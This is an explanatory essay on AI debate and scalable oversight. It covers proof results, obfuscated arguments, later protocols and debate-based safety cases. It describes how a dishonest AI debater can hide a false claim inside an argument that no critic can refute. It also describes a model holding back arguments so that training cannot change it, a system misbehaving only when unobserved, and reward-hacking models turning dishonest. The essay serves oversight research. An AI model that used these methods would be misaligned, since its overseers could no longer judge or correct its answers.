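Training first removes the obvious errors, which makes the system much more accurate. Subtle errors then slowly displace right answers because the overseer accepts those errors more often than right answers. If she accepted 95% of right answers instead of 80%, accuracy would keep rising, although her detection rate would still fall to about 10%. The long-run result therefore depends on whether she accepts some kind of wrong answer more often than the right one, which can't be inferred from her 86% detection rate before training.

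The damage may also spread to other tasks. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also acted dishonestly and harmfully outside coding. After training a system against an overseer, a developer should measure the overseer's detection rate again and have another overseer, who played no part in the training, judge the same answers.

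### Proofs about debate with unlimited debaters

Researchers have tried to design debates in which honesty provably wins, however capable the debaters are. Irving and colleagues gave the first such result in 2018. They showed that, with a suitable judge and perfect play, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

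One example is counting the primes below a very large number. Alice, the first debater, states the total and how many primes lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob, her opponent, says which. Alice splits that half again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. For a range up to 10¹⁰⁰ this takes about 330 rounds, although nobody could test all the numbers in the range.

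The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never errs on the final simple question. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect real systems to achieve its result. Their practical case rests on the empirical claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the theorem doesn't establish for human judges and real questions. The theorem also doesn't show whether training would lead to honest play. They worry that both debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again.

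Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the judge needs to read very little, so her time is not the main obstacle. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step in a computation, and the other, Bob, points to a step that he says is wrong. For a million simple logical steps, the judge reads about 23 bits (20 to find the step and three to check it). But this proof too assumes all-powerful debaters, so Bob can always find the wrong step.

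### Obfuscated arguments

Real debaters can't always find it. Suppose Alice defends the false claim that 8,051 is prime. A number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, which here is just under 90, so she makes three claims:

- No number from 2 to 30 divides 8,051.
- No number from 31 to 60 divides it.
- No number from 61 to 89 divides it.

The last claim is false because 83 divides 8,051, and Bob can find this out in a few minutes. If the number has 617 digits instead, Alice can split the possible factors into ranges in the same way. Both debaters can quickly test whether the number is prime and learn that it isn't, so Bob knows that one of her claims is false. He would have to find a factor to say which one, and nobody has a practical way to do that. The judge sees an orderly argument and an opponent who can't point to a mistake in it.

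This is an *obfuscated argument*. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano use a similar example but don't think it would cause trouble in practice, since a judge could learn that failing to find a factor proves little. Their experiments with human debaters on physics questions concerned them more. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they had studied.

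A debater can use the method without knowing where her own argument fails. She picks a related claim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues that this claim is true and supports her answer, then defends that claim in the same way. After many repetitions, either she is defending something true or she has collected enough false claims to support almost anything.

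Judges can't just reject long arguments, because an honest expert may also need a long argument that a single mistake would invalidate. If one step of a 1,000-step argument is wrong, checking 20 steps at random finds it only 2% of the time. The other 98% of the time, the judge sees 20 correct steps, just as she would with an honest argument. Barnes and Christiano concluded that their earlier hope for debate had been "overly optimistic". When debaters have limited computing power, we can trust only arguments that are small enough for the debaters to find any flaw, or robust enough that a wrong conclusion would require many flaws.

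### Protocols for debaters with limited computing power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) covers arguments that a debater can check in full. One debater writes out its complete reasoning in steps that people could in principle judge. The other goes through the reasoning, and a person checks only what it disputes. The paper proves that the honest side can win with a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and that the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the reasoning. For example, raters training a model to draft contracts would read a few sentences per contract.

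The proof applies only if the reasoning can be written out. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts often trust a concept because of long experience, and can't break their reasons into steps a layperson could check. The proof doesn't establish how much of an advanced system's reasoning would have the same problem.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) lets Alice divide a question into parts without writing everything out. Bob estimates how likely each of her claims is to be true, and no longer has to find the false part. Alice scores by picking a wrong estimate and saying whether it is too high or too low. With the 617-digit number, Bob can spread his doubt over all the ranges. Alice doesn't know which range contains the factor either, so she can't show that any particular estimate is unreasonable, and she scores very little.

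Some Bob can provably hold a dishonest Alice to a low score, on average over many questions, without using vastly more computation than she does. But the computation he needs grows steeply with the number of parts into which she divides each claim. One factor in the bound is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten, so she has to divide each claim into only a few parts at a time.

An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if she has a *stable* argument, one that small changes in the probabilities of its parts can't overturn. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the majority holds even if a few turn out to be flawed. A mathematical proof isn't stable, since one wrong step ruins it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computer-checkable proofs for mathematical claims and debate for the rest. When Alice has no stable argument, the protocol may reject a true answer,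 but an honest Bob can still defeat a false one.

The theorem has two practical gaps. Its guarantee holds only on average, so it allows some wrong answers. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists, and its procedure for constructing him needs the correct answers, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find him. The first preprint had an error in its main theorem, which three of the current authors found and corrected.

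### A guarantee for every question

Li and colleagues removed the first of these gaps in October 2026. Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 papers support her conclusion and that a majority is enough. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one-in-four chance of finding a false one. If Alice claims only 50 supporting papers, one false claim could decide the result, and a random check would probably miss it. The protocol therefore also lets Bob win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to a few false claims.

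Bob doesn't need to know which claims are false, so his chance of catching her doesn't depend on how much more capable she is. The multiplication check has the same property, but this method can require many human judgements. If each paper's reliability rests on another such vote, and so on for five levels, one debate catches a false conclusion with a probability of at least (1/4)⁵, or about one in 1,000. Catching it 95% of the time would take about 3,000 debates, each ending in a human judgement. That is a lot of work for one answer, though 3,000 is far fewer than the 9.5 billion items at the bottom of the argument.

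Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better with the same kind of argument if it uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. To do fundamentally better, a new debate format would have to rely on some further assumption about human judgement.

In all these proofs, the judge's answers are the standard of truth, and even a small rate of human error can hide the difference between an honest debater and a dishonest one. If the judge gives the wrong verdict in 1% of the 3,000 debates, an honest Alice will lose about 30 of them and a dishonest one about 33. Running many more debates would average out these errors if they were random, but not if all the judges made the same ones.

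### Two outlooks

Geoffrey Irving, Jan Leike and Paul Christiano have argued that checking with AI help can keep up with more capable systems. Irving and colleagues suggest there is a threshold of judging ability above which only the debaters' abilities limit debate, but they regard it as an open question whether people are above it. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike relied on evaluation being easier than production, and argued that AI assistants can make evaluation easier still. Christiano argued in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that people can often recognise good safety research they couldn't have done themselves, and that experiments can reveal many failures before they become dangerous.

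The "Eliezer" of that title is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless its developers change course. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that people could not check any AI output powerful enough to remove the danger before acting on it. He also argues that human raters make systematic errors, which a system trained on their feedback would learn. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, disputes the more general premise that checking work is easier than producing it in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but there is no general method for telling whether someone else's program will stop. Wentworth has also argued that trial and error can't fix problems that nobody notices.

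Optimists and pessimists can both accept that some work is easy to check and some isn't, but they disagree about which kind the most dangerous decisions are. The most important of these is deciding whether a plan for controlling a more capable system will work. The optimists expect that a critic about as capable as the plan's author can find a serious flaw and break it down until a person can confirm it. The pessimists expect that the critic will also miss some fatal flaws, and that others will depend on ideas the judge can't assess. They also expect fewer chances to recover from a mistake.

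Much of the existing evidence fits both views. Unaided overseers miss more of a stronger model's errors, but the optimists never proposed leaving overseers unaided. The gains Elasky and colleagues found from a good critic favour the optimists, but only for problems with checkable answers and critics that nobody had asked to deceive. Obfuscated arguments, which Christiano himself helped to identify, favour the pessimists. The later protocols partly address that problem for stable arguments, but nobody knows how many important safety arguments are stable.

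A more decisive experiment would use safety research itself. One group would write research plans, some with a hidden flaw that would make the plan fail, and judges with AI critics would try to tell the good plans from the bad. The experimenters would then repeat the test with the same judges but with stronger models writing the plans and equally strong models criticising them. If the judges kept catching flaws and accepting good plans at the same rates, that would be evidence for the optimists. If they increasingly missed the flaws or believed invented ones, that would support the pessimists. The experiment would still cover only flaws that somebody knew how to plant.

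### Safety standards and safety cases

Measured oversight falls far short of the safety standards in other dangerous industries. Engels and colleagues cite a limit for nuclear reactors of one case of core damage in 10,000 years. If a developer oversaw one new system a year and a single failure meant disaster, meeting that limit would require a success rate of 99.99%, or an overseer lead of 1,600 domain Elo points. Even for debate, the best of the four games, the estimated success rate at a gap of 400 points is barely better than guessing.

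The comparison becomes even harder when oversight means checking many separate actions. At 1,000 checks a day, an overseer who fails once in 10,000 checks will fail about every ten days. To fail only once in 10,000 years, the overseer could fail no more than once in about 3.7 billion checks. Not every missed error leads to serious harm, so a developer also needs to know how often one does and what other safeguards might prevent that harm.

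Direct testing can't establish rates this low. Fifty successes in a row, the most any one pairing could achieve in Wargames, show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 6%. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. Engineers can't observe a reactor for 10,000 years either, so they combine the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts into an estimate for the whole plant. This is reasonable because when a pump fails doesn't depend on whether anyone is inspecting it. A deceptive AI system might misbehave only when it isn't being watched, in which case neither past trials nor component failure rates would be a safe guide.

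In 2026, leading developers said that their strongest models needed closer monitoring and additional safeguards. To justify using such a model, a developer could write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The argument depends on four claims, and the table lists suggested evidence for each.

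| Claim | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
| Training has made the agent good at debate | It keeps winning against newly trained opponents, and it didn't hold back arguments during training |
| A good debater in this protocol is mostly honest | The protocol's assumptions hold for the agent's real work, including stable arguments and judges without shared errors |
| The agent stays honest in use | Debate training continues after deployment, with regular checks on new tasks |
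| The setting can tolerate the remaining errors | No small number of bad answers could cause a disaster |

The first claim is harder to support than win rates suggest. Training can reinforce only what the agent tries, so an agent that deliberately avoided certain arguments could keep training from changing how it uses them. The assumptions that Elasky and colleagues list for such a case include exploration, convergence of the training, and a solution to obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the sketch, acknowledge that the sketch still has many gaps.

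The last claim limits where a developer could use the argument. An agent that is honest on 99.9% of questions gives ten dishonest answers in 10,000. That may be acceptable if the agent runs thousands of small experiments and people repeat the important ones, but not if one of the ten could be about whether the next system is safe to deploy.
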